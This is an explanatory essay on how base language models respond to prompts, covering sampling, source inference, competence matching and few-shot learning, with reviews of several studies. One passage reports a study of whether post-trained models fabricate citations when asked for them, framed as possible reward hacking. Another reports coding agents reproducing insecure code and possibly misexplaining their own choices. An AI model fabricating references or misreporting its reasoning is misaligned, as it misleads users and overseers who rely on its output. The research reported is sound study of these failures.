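# Steering base language models with prompts, and what their behaviour shows about what they have learned

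## What is a base model, and what does it do with a prompt?

A base language model is a neural network that has been trained only to predict text. In this training, called pretraining, its developers run it over a very large collection of documents (web pages, books, computer code, forum threads) and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, until it is good at guessing what comes next in each document. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all went through pretraining, but most people only use them after further training has turned them into chat models, which answer users in a dialogue.

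A base model can translate a sentence or write a working program, but only when that is a likely continuation of the text it is given. People who use base models therefore adjust that text, the prompt, until the output they want is a likely continuation. Some put a few solved examples before the new case. Others write the opening of a document in which the answer would naturally come next, or generate several continuations and keep the one they like. This was the normal way to use a large language model until instruction-following models took over in 2022. Now it is mainly specialists who prompt base models, and the results are still unreliable, but the successes and failures are evidence about what models learn in pretraining.

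### Predicting the next token

Language models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Tortoises" might be one token in one model and three in another. Alibaba's Qwen team lists 248,320 entries (after padding) in the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a base model from 2026. Given any sequence of tokens, a language model assigns each entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

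That is enough to define a probability for whole documents. For a text of T tokens, the chain rule of probability gives

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. This rule holds for any distribution over sequences, so a model that got every next-token probability right would also have the right probability for every complete text, such as a recipe or a court judgment.

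During pretraining, the developers adjust the model to lower the sum of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ over the collection. A token the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The easiest way to lower this total is to learn whatever helps with prediction. Spelling and grammar help everywhere, arithmetic helps at the end of a worked calculation, and some grasp of who is writing, and for whom, helps nearly everywhere.

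To generate text, a program runs the same predictions forwards. It fixes the prompt as the first tokens, gets the model's probabilities for the next one, draws a token at random according to them, adds it to the text and starts again. This is sampling. Take as the prompt a bare question, "How long do tortoises live?", and suppose that only five tokens could follow it. The numbers here are invented:

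| Next token | What it probably begins | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How | the same question again, or one like it | 0.50 | 0.769 | 0.526 |
| Tortoises | an answer | 0.20 | 0.123 | 0.211 |
| I | the asker's own story | 0.15 | 0.069 | 0.158 |
| What | a different question | 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.105 |
| Posted | the date line of a forum | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0 |

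The column for temperature 1 holds the model's own probabilities. Suppose the draw gives "How". The text is now "How long do tortoises live? How", and the model produces a new table for the next token. If "big" has probability 0.2 in that table, then by the chain rule the two-token continuation "How big" had probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 before the draw. Ordinary sampling never removes a token, so an unlucky draw stays in the text and affects the probabilities of everything after it, which is one reason long outputs can break down.

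Temperature changes how sharply the draw favours the likely tokens. At temperature τ the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and divides by the new total:

$$p_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each of the five probabilities and divides by the sum of the squares, 0.325. This raises the probability of "How" from 0.5 to 0.769. At a temperature of 2, the program takes square roots before dividing by their sum, and the probability of "Posted" rises from 0.05 to about 0.11. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

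Top-p keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least p, then discards the rest and rescales what is left. With p at 0.9, the first three tokens reach only 0.85 and the fourth brings the sum to 0.95, so "Posted" is discarded. In a real vocabulary, top-p removes many thousands of tokens, each very unlikely but together likely enough to derail a long text eventually. People often use temperature and top-p together. Applying a temperature of 0.5 and then top-p at 0.9 leaves only "How", "Tortoises" and "I", with rescaled probabilities of 0.8, 0.128 and 0.072.

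In the "Tortoises" row, lowering the temperature made an answer less likely, from 0.20 down to 0.123. Lower temperature and top-p settings only keep the output closer to the text the model already gives high probability after the prompt, and after a bare question that text may well not be an answer. A lower setting therefore doesn't necessarily make the model more obedient.

### Continuing a text and answering a question

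What base models do with a bare question is fairly well known. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list four typical results. With the tortoise question (the wording is made up) they might look like this:

- The model repeats the question: "How long do tortoises live? How long do tortoises live?"
- It adds more questions: "What do tortoises eat? Can tortoises swim?"
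- It adds context about the question: "My uncle left me one last spring and the vet couldn't tell me its age."
- It does answer, but in a form that people do not want: "depends, ours is older than my dad".

Each of these is a plausible way for the text to continue. A page of frequently asked questions goes on with more questions, someone posting on a pet forum explains why they are asking, and the reply underneath is often short and not much help. Lin and colleagues regard the behaviour as expected, since nobody has trained these models to respond to users. A base model just continues the text it is given, so it tends to answer a question when the prompt is the kind of text that an answer follows.

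Requests to base models also differ in form from requests to chat models. The example request in *Getting Started with Base Models*, an undated guide for hobbyists, contains the model's name, a piece of text, a limit of 150 tokens, a temperature of 0.7 and the number of continuations wanted. It has no separate field for a user's message. Software for chat models puts markers around the user's words to distinguish them from the assistant's.

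Post-training gives those markers their effect. Lin and colleagues describe two stages. Developers first train the base model on pairs of instructions and good answers. Then they train a separate reward model to score outputs as people would, and adjust the language model towards outputs that score well. Many developers now add further training for step-by-step reasoning or for handling images. The resulting model still predicts the next token, and a program still samples from it in the same way, but the probabilities have changed. After a user's question, the likely next tokens are now those of an assistant's answer.

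Base models and post-trained models can respond differently to the same request. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to twelve open-weight models, some base and some at various stages of post-training. For each model, he varied only whether the prompt asked for citations. Asking for them sharply raised the rate of fabricated citations in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the gap between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. The three base models in the original set fabricated less when asked, though a fourth added later, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more.

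Naboulsi set out to test whether training rewards had taught the models to fake scholarship. He concludes that the data cannot prove it, because plain instruction-following would produce the same pattern. For the contrast between base and chat models, that alternative explanation is the interesting one. To a post-trained model, "cite your sources" is an order to fill, with real references or without. To a base model it is one more sentence of context. (The low rate in base models is no proof of honesty, since a text that never gets round to citing anything contains no false citations.)

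### Who uses base models now

People use base models mostly to train other models. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base as meant for fine-tuning, experiments with in-context learning (getting new behaviour from the prompt alone, with the weights unchanged) and other research, and "not direct interaction". The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, builds its Olmo models in the open and trains several kinds of model from its base models. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes one that gives short answers, another that reasons at length, and a third, "RL Zero", for studying reinforcement learning that begins directly from the base model.

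Researchers who want to know what post-training did to a model must also have the base model to compare it with, as Naboulsi did.

Simulating people is a newer use, and base models may be the better tool for it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments from 208,021 participants and measured how much probability various models assigned to the responses people actually gave. Base models predicted these responses better than their own post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was slight (0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, below what psychologists usually call a small effect), but it recurred across three model families. Binz and colleagues note that most earlier studies of this kind used post-trained models because they are easier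 to get and prompt.

A small community of writers also uses base models for what it calls "looming". A writer has the model produce several continuations, picks one, and branches again from there, creating a tree of drafts. *Getting Started with Base Models* points writers to a plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian that supports this.

### Which base models people can get in late 2026

All of these uses depend on access to base models, which has become uneven. Most models that the public can download are open-weight, a term that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes from "open source" because the developer provides the weights but not the training code or data. Open-weight releases often include only the finished chat model, not the base model.

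Some very large base models can be downloaded. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released its V4 family in April 2026, and its model card lists two base versions, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Few individuals own hardware that could run either. Smaller ones come from projects that also publish their data and code. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, lists base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of models, announces base models with 8 and 70 billion. The Apertus team also released the checkpoints from the later training stages separately, so that others can follow step by step how the base model becomes an assistant.

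Other families now release fewer base models. According to Binz and colleagues, the latest generations of Qwen have none in the larger sizes, which is why the model that best matched human behaviour in their tests was an old one, Qwen2.5-72B. *Kimi K2 Base*, Moonshot AI's card for another large Chinese model, had already compared that model with Qwen2.5-72B because Qwen had not released the base version of the 235-billion-parameter successor to Qwen2.5-72B.

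The public now has almost no access to closed base models. OpenAI used to sell access to base models through its Completions interface, which takes a text and returns a continuation. In 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* labelled that interface "legacy" and said the company had no plans to release new models on it publicly. OpenAI did replace its ageing GPT-3 base models with babbage-002 and the larger davinci-002, which OpenAI's *davinci-002* describes as "not trained with instruction following". Microsoft gives 27 January 2025 as the date its cloud service retired both models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* then set 28 September 2026 as OpenAI's own shutdown date for them. A later edition of that list, updated to November 2026, doesn't include either model among the pending shutdowns. So davinci-002 is almost certainly gone, although that edition covers only future shutdowns and doesn't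 confirm it. *Getting Started with Base Models* describes the base version of GPT-4 as open to private researchers only.

A user who has a model's weights may still not know how it was trained. One developer asked the Qwen team whether Qwen3.5-9B-Base had received any assistant-style training, because its description appeared to say both that it was "pre-trained only" and that it had also been post-trained. The same question is reasonable to ask about any recent base model, given how much chat text newer pretraining data contains.

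Little about the training data of most base models is public. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 selected pretrained releases against 24 disclosure requirements. The 27 open-weight entries met about five on average, and the 14 more fully open ones about sixteen. None of the open-weight entries, and only three of the more open ones, adequately disclosed what share of the training text came from each domain. They stress that a zero means only that the disclosure was insufficient, and can't be used to judge what the developer actually did. Whether "How long do tortoises live?" leads to an encyclopedia entry or a pet forum depends partly on how much of each the model saw, and for most base models that figure is not public.

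## Why does a base model not simply do what it is asked?

The main explanation of why base models don't reliably follow requests is that the prompt serves as evidence about its source, meaning the kind of author, document and occasion that could have produced the text so far. The model continues the text as such a source would, so a request changes the output only by changing how likely each source is. A bare question such as "How long do tortoises live?" fits many kinds of text, and the model divides its probability among the ways they would continue.

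### The mixture of sources

Write x for the prompt, y for a possible continuation and s for a source. The law of total probability gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{s} p(y \mid x, s)\, p(s \mid x)$$

Each term is the probability of the continuation if the text comes from source s, weighted by the probability that it does come from s. When the user adds some text a to the prompt, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

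$$p(s \mid x, a) = \frac{p(a \mid x, s)\, p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s'} p(a \mid x, s')\, p(s' \mid x)}$$

When text is added to a prompt, a source becomes more probable if it is more likely than the other sources to contain that text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question on its own comes from a quiz list with probability 0.6, from a question-and-answer page with probability 0.3 and from a forum thread with probability 0.1. The user then types "A:" on the next line.

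| Source | Weight after the question alone | Probability of "A:" next | Product | Weight after "A:" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiz list | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.038 |
| Question-and-answer page | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.949 |
| Forum thread | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.013 |

The products add up to 0.158, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Adding "A:" has raised the probability of the answer page from 30% to about 95%. The total is also the probability that the model would have written "A:" on its own, which is about one time in six. A user who types "A:" ensures that the model continues from there every time.

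The formula describes the prediction and need not describe the model's internal working. It holds for any collection of documents that someone could sort into sources, and a model that predicts the collection well has to arrive at roughly the same probabilities. It could do so without representing any sources, as an impossibly large lookup table would. (Xie and colleagues' Bayesian theory of few-shot prompts rests on the same kind of sum.)

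People can sort documents however they like, so the formula alone rules out very little. To make specific predictions, the explanation also needs the useful categories to be broad. If "careless programmer" is such a category, then one sloppy line in the prompt should make many other kinds of sloppiness more likely in the output.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues formalised this claim and tested it on a toy case in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). They treat every text as coming from an agent with its own beliefs and style, and agents as belonging to groups, some of which are mostly truthful. They trained a small network from scratch on arithmetic equations by fictional agents, with each equation starting with its agent's label. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the data, two agents used the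 true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about different operators, so no agent was reliable overall.

The experiment tested whether a simple classifier could use the network's internal activations to predict if its next answer would be true, for operators the classifier had not seen. It could when the training data contained generally truthful agents, and it did worse when they were missing. So a network can learn to represent reliability as a general trait of an author from prediction alone, if its training text includes generally truthful authors. Web text is much messier, and most of it isn't labelled to show who can be trusted.

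### Instructions, stray details and competence

An instruction is weak evidence that a competent answer follows. Suppose the user writes "Answer the following question." above the tortoise question instead of "A:" after it. That line is more common in quiz lists than on answer pages, and in a quiz list the question is followed by another question. If the line has probability 0.02 in a quiz list, 0.01 on an answer page and 0.001 in a forum thread, the weight of the answer page falls from 30% to about 20%, so the request makes an answer less likely. This effect should be weaker the more chat transcripts the model's training data contains, because in those transcripts an answer usually follows the instruction.

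In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) consider a user who wants GPT-3 to act as a good tutor and writes "be very thorough, explain things simply, and point out if I'm wrong". They warn that GPT-3 could just as well continue with a comic dialogue in which the tutor finds fault with everything and grows more and more exasperated, since story writers do set up jokes that way.

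They trace the difficulty to a mistake about whose continuation the model predicts. The model's probabilities cover the ways anyone might have continued the text under any plausible circumstances, so two samples from one ambiguous prompt may contradict each other as two strangers would. They advise writing a prompt that is consistent with the desired continuation and inconsistent with undesired ones.

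Steering a base model with a prompt is hard in practice because everything in the prompt counts as evidence about the source of the text, including details the user didn't intend. For example, a model asked how long tortoises live might assign a 40% probability to the text coming from an edited reference work and 60% to it coming from an open site where anybody can reply. If reference works give the right lifespan 95% of the time and open sites 60%, the model's chance of answering correctly is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 74%. If the user mistypes "tortoises" as "tortoise's", and that kind of error appears in 1% of the questions in reference works and 10% of those on open sites, the probability of a reference work drops to about 6% and the chance of a correct answer to 62%.

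The apostrophe makes the model put less weight on the source that would give the right answer. The model's knowledge of tortoises hasn't changed, and the right answer still has a 95% probability given that source. This is competence matching, in which the output tends to be about as competent as the source that the prompt suggests, even when the model could do better.

### Two early tests

Two papers from 2021 tested whether real models behave this way, one with common misconceptions and one with faulty computer code.

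Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which cover subjects such as health, law and conspiracies. Some people get these questions wrong because of a false belief. The researchers tried a first batch on the largest GPT-3 model and kept the 437 that it did not consistently answer correctly. They wrote the other 380 without this check. In the prompts for the GPT models, each question followed some ordinary trivia questions. The models answered with greedy decoding, and people judged the answers.

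The best result was 58% true answers, from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. A human participant scored 94%. Within each family, the larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model in the same family about one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

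The explanation in terms of sources predicts this, because a model that has learned people's writing better will give more probability to the misconceptions they often state. But the mirror example also shows a weakness in the scoring. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids saying anything false, so "no comment" passes, and a small model can score well with useless answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans therefore also compared the probabilities that the models gave to ready-made true and false answers, where evasion doesn't help, and found that larger models did worse there too.

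They checked whether odd wording caused the problem. They changed one to three words to turn their questions into plain trivia of the same form, and the larger models did better than the small ones on these new questions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. The problem therefore comes mostly from what the questions ask about.

Competence matching also requires that the model could have given the true answer, and *TruthfulQA* offers less evidence of that. Changing the prompt affected how often the largest GPT-3 avoided falsehoods, but hardly affected how often its answers were both true and informative. With the best prompt, only 21% were both. The prompts seem to have made the model more evasive without bringing out much hidden knowledge. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model imitated common errors, but only partial evidence that it was capable of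 better answers than it gave.

The test with code comes closer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, a set of GPT models they had trained further on public GitHub code. Codex was not a pure base model, but this extra training was also next-token prediction and did not aim to please users. For 30 programming problems, they wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early or a one-character slip. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three solved problems. The three solutions were correct in one condition and had the bugs in another. Automatic tests checked whether the new program worked.

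Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. The new task didn't use the buggy functions, so they couldn't break the new program directly. The results with correct examples also show that the models could do better, since the two prompts had the same format and nearly the same content. Chen and colleagues then added a comment that asked for correct code "even if the previous code contains bugs". The comment closed only a small part of the gap. This fits the idea that an instruction is weak evidence of what comes next, since very few programmers write such a comment under their own buggy code and then write code without bugs.

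*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, points out that larger Codex models still produced more correct code overall, including after buggy prompts. The gap grew because they improved even more after clean prompts.

### Do newer models still do this?

No one seems to have published a rerun of either experiment on the base models of 2025 or 2026, so whether larger base models still repeat more misconceptions than smaller ones is an open question. A rerun of *TruthfulQA* would also be harder to interpret now. *HalluLens* (2025), which reviews tests of factual accuracy, warns that some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong or out of date, and that the model originally used for automatic scoring is obsolete.

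Related work suggests that models still imitate human errors and that faulty context still influences them. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including the open completion models CodeLlama, StarCoder2 and Gemma, the beginnings of real Java files, up to a line that had once contained a bug. On average, the models wrote the buggy version about as often as the correct one, and 44% of their bugs were identical to the historical bug. Because the text stopped before the error, it gave no particular sign of a careless author. The result therefore shows imitation of the training data, perhaps from memory, and isn't evidence for or against competence matching.

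Context also influences the newest coding agents, which are chat models that can read and edit files. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a security-critical passage from real C and C++ projects and had agents write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the needed safety check or lacked it. When the check was missing, the share of secure output was lower for all five agents, by 35.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. Warning the agents against bringing in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap but didn't close it, much like the comment given to Codex five years earlier.

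These agents have had extensive post-training, so the result shows that training a model to be helpful doesn't remove the influence of faulty surroundings. It can't show what a current base model would do. The agents often had the relevant knowledge, since they found the flaw about 70% of the time when Sun and colleagues asked them to review the insecure code they had written.

Recent evidence on factual questions is thinner. In *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), further training with rewards based on a collection of texts raised the TruthfulQA scores of six models by an average of 9.6 points. Across five sets of questions, the largest Qwen3 model gained more than twice as much as the smaller ones, and the paper conjectures that richer knowledge helps a model select and connect facts it already has. But the smaller Llama model gained more than the larger one, and further training can also add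 knowledge.

### Inferred source, missing ability or copied pattern

Bad output may also have simpler causes. The model may be unable to do the task, the unusual prompt may make its output worse, or the model may copy a pattern in the prompt without making anything like a judgement about the author.

Some failures are plainly due to a lack of ability. Lin, Hilton and Evans mention that GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, when the right answer is 152,643. Hardly anyone will have written that wrong answer, so imitation can't explain it. They expected larger models to make fewer mistakes of this kind and more of the kind that people make, so their comparison across model sizes helps to distinguish the two. If a model succeeds with a different prompt that gives no help with the answer, that is also evidence that it has the ability. Failure with every prompt tried is much weaker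 evidence that it lacks the ability, because training sometimes brings out abilities that prompting misses.

Chen and colleagues considered whether buggy prompts might make the model perform worse just because they were unfamiliar. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it with equally unusual prompts that had no bugs.

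Buggy code can cause a large drop in performance even if the model infers nothing about the programmer. In a later experiment, *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) placed the potential bug inside the half-written program that the model had to finish. The share of programs that passed the tests fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3.1%, lower than when the models started from scratch. A model that overlooked the bug and continued as if the code were fine would fail in the same way. The paper tentatively offers a similar explanation, that the models ignore small changes and fall back on common patterns. The Codex experiment had a smaller effect but is the better test of competence matching, because its bugs were in separate functions.

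When a base model writes worse code after faulty code, it may be inferring that the programmer is careless. The hardest alternative to exclude is that it is copying the mistakes it has seen. If the model infers carelessness, a missing password check in one file should make every sort of mistake more likely in the next, whereas copying should increase only similar mistakes.

Sun and colleagues ran nearly this comparison on their agents, in a separate set of tasks where the agent wrote a new web application next to finished ones. Finished applications with flaws that could also occur in the new program lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 points on average, while those with flaws that could not occur in it changed the share only a little. In the C and C++ tasks, when asked to explain their insecure choices, the agents attributed 76.5% of them to following code elsewhere in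 the project. Copying therefore looks like the better explanation for these agents, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. The main effect was only 3.4 points, so a weak general effect would be easy to miss, and the agents' explanations of their own behaviour may be wrong.

A second experiment by Joshi and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. The share of true answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't help. If truthfulness were a broad trait that the model can turn up or down, one would expect changes to spread across unrelated topics in this way.

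Joshi and colleagues concede that part of the gain may come from a shortcut, because many of the questions rest on a false assumption and the right answer is often just "no". Their results on a separate set of 83 misconceptions strengthen this worry. There the same training raised true answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers generalised more clearly, cutting true answers to 31%.

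Extending the Codex experiment to current base models could settle the question. One group of prompts would contain solutions with one kind of bug, and the tests would check the model's new program for a different kind. A second group would contain code that is equally odd but correct, with strange variable names for example. The model would need to solve the same problems after clean examples. If the unrelated bugs then became more common after buggy examples but not after odd ones, copying, confusion and inability would all explain the result poorly. Chen and colleagues made their data public, so much of the material already exists.

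## What do examples in the prompt teach the model?

In the Codex experiment, each prompt held three solved problems before the new one. Researchers call this a few-shot prompt. Here is one for judging restaurant reviews, with made-up text:

```
Cold soup, and nobody came when we waved. -> negative
Best dumplings I have had in years. -> positive
We waited an hour for a table. ->
```

The user can let the model continue after the last arrow, or compare the probabilities it gives to "positive" and "negative" there. The examples can show almost anything, including whole conversations with an assistant. The model's weights don't change, so the examples affect its output only as part of the text it continues.

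Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the method famous with GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. They tested it with an instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit into the 2,048 tokens it could read, usually 10 to 100. They drew the examples at random from each task's training set and put one or two line breaks between them. Two of the tests asked factual questions and gave the model nothing to look the answers up in:

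| Test | No examples | One example | Many examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |

GPT-3's score on WebQuestions almost tripled when the prompt included a few dozen solved questions, although these can't contain the answers to all the others. Brown and colleagues suggest that the dataset's questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of what GPT-3 had seen in training. If so, the examples mainly showed the model what kind of answer to give.

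Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Nothing in the plain passage shows that the next word must be the last, so a language model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. They therefore turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises. GPT-3 scored 86.4% with many such examples, compared with 76.2% for the plain passage without any. With one example it scored only 72.5%, perhaps because one is too few to make the pattern clear. The exercise format also lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so the examples help only if a model is good enough to pick up the pattern.

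### Learning a task or locating one

These scores don't make clear whether GPT-3 learned anything new from the examples, and Brown and colleagues say they don't know. They describe a range of possibilities, from recognising a task already in the training data to learning a skill from scratch, and think the answer may differ between tasks. They think the model learns to unscramble words from the prompt, but must have learned to translate during pretraining.

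Reynolds and McDonell argued that the examples mostly locate a task the model can already do. Ten pairs of sentences can't teach anybody French, so a model that translates well after ten pairs must have known French before. They tested this on two smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, by varying the prompt for translating French into English. The scores are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

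| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language names and colons, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language names and colons, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful" translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The colon prompt is "French:" followed by the phrase, with "English:" on the next line. Without any examples, it beat OpenAI's ten-example prompt on Curie but not on Babbage. A sentence announcing that a masterful translator "flawlessly translates the phrase" beat OpenAI's prompt on both models. The colon prompt's scores with and without examples are better evidence of what examples contribute, because only the number of examples changes. Ten examples added 0.6 points on Babbage and 0.1 on Curie. A single example made both models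 worse, and Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the outputs that GPT-3 was treating it as an earlier part of the same story.

The test covers only one task. OpenAI had also reported scores of 36.4 and 38.3 for models of about these sizes with 64 examples, better than any in the table. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't fit 64 examples into the public interface, and most of their reruns of OpenAI's other prompts scored lower than the published figures. So the test shows that a poor score without examples may be due to the prompt, but not that examples are useless for translation.

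### Examples as evidence about the source

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the idea of locating a task. Its "concept" corresponds to the source in the mixture formula. For example, encyclopedia biographies tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model that has learned this pattern can complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

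Suppose that θ* is the concept behind the examples and θ is some other concept. After n examples, their relative weights are

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\theta^* \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\, e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}, \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

Here $r_n$ is the average evidence per example for the wrong concept. If it settles at a negative number, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially as the user adds examples, and the model ends up predicting as if it had been told the task.

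Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right concept starts at a probability of 1% and all the others together at 99%, and that each example is ten times as likely under the right concept. After three examples, the odds for the right concept rise from 1:99 to 1000:99, a probability of 91%. Real prompts do worse because of the joins between examples. For instance, no biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". If each join is four times as likely under the wrong concepts, an example and its join favour the right concept only by a factor of 2.5. The right concept's probability is then about 14% after three examples and 71% after six. If each join were more than ten times as likely under the wrong concepts, every further example would lower that probability.

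Xie and colleagues' main theorem is roughly that the prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows, if the evidence inside each example outweighs the error from the joins between examples. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence, some of it in the inputs rather than the answers.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The model must fit its training distribution exactly. Each document must come from a single concept through a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each. The concept behind the examples must also be among those in the training data.

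Xie and colleagues then built a small artificial language to match. They generated 1,000 documents, about ten million tokens, from five concepts and trained small networks on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It didn't rise when the training documents all came from one concept or were random text. Nor did it rise when the examples came from five concepts absent from training, as one would expect if examples can only help a model locate what it has already learned.

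It is doubtful how far this carries over to real models. Training on five concepts does little to make a model learn anything more general. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which transformers, the type of network behind current language models, imitated a Bayesian predictor and also handled classes of functions that were not in their training data. There is also evidence against the Bayesian part. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports a finding from the same year that language models violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learning requires when the order of the data carries no information. If a Bayesian model drew further examples from its own predictions and added them to the prompt, its prediction for the next case might change, but on average it should stay the same. So real models probably follow the formula only approximately.

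### When correct labels matter

If the examples only locate a task, wrong answers in them might do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They ran each of six models in two ways, once to predict the label from the text and once to predict the text from the label. Their prompts normally had 16 examples, and in one condition they replaced each example's label with one drawn at random.

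With random labels, almost every model lost between 0 and 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, and the models still did better than with no examples. Because a random label is right half the time when there are only two, Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10% on classification but still did better than with no examples. On multiple choice, it kept 97% of the gain from having examples.

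Other changes lowered scores more. In most set-ups, replacing the input texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly show the model what sort of text to expect, which labels are possible and how the two are laid out.

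That conclusion is reasonable for the tasks tested, but some of the small losses are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Several models that predicted the label directly were hardly better than guessing on many of the classification sets even with correct labels, so wrong labels couldn't lower their scores much. The least affected model wasn't a pure base model, because it had received extra training on few-shot prompts. GPT-3 was evaluated on only six of the 26 tests.

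Later work found cases where the labels matter a good deal. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that their effect depends partly on the wordiness of the prompt and the size of the model. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when the examples were chosen to resemble the test case, random labels significantly lowered the scores on almost all the datasets tested. This makes sense if the model copies labels from the examples, because the label on a nearly identical review is a much better clue to the right answer than the label on an unrelated one.

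The number of examples also matters. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, had models detect online advertising for things like drugs, weapons and illegal gambling. In one test they swapped the labels "benign" and "illicit". With fewer than 16 examples, Mistral, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, did badly, apparently because it relied on the labels' ordinary meanings. With 32 or more, it did about as well as with the normal labels, or slightly better. When it had to sort the texts into 13 categories, it never did as well with arbitrary labels, such as letters, as with meaningful ones, even when given more examples.

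Mistral could hardly have located a ready-made task in which "benign" means illicit, so it must have got the rule from the examples. One could still say that it located a more general task, since many documents define their own codes and predicting them well requires working out the code. But if that counts as locating a task, there is little difference between locating a task and learning one.

Wu and colleagues ran this test on a chat model, so it is only indirect evidence about base models. Together with the earlier results, it suggests that a few examples mostly establish the subject, the format and the possible answers, and that the labels matter more when there are many examples or when some closely resemble the new case. Where correct labels matter little, the model might be able to supply its own instead of needing labels from people.

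### Why order, wording and layout matter

Small changes to a few-shot prompt can change the results a lot. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2021 that in some settings the choice of prompt moves accuracy from near chance to near the best known result, according to *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* (Logan, Balažević and colleagues, 2022). Lu and colleagues reported similar sensitivity in 2021. The order of the examples also affects accuracy. Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of sets of four examples in their artificial language, and accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set.

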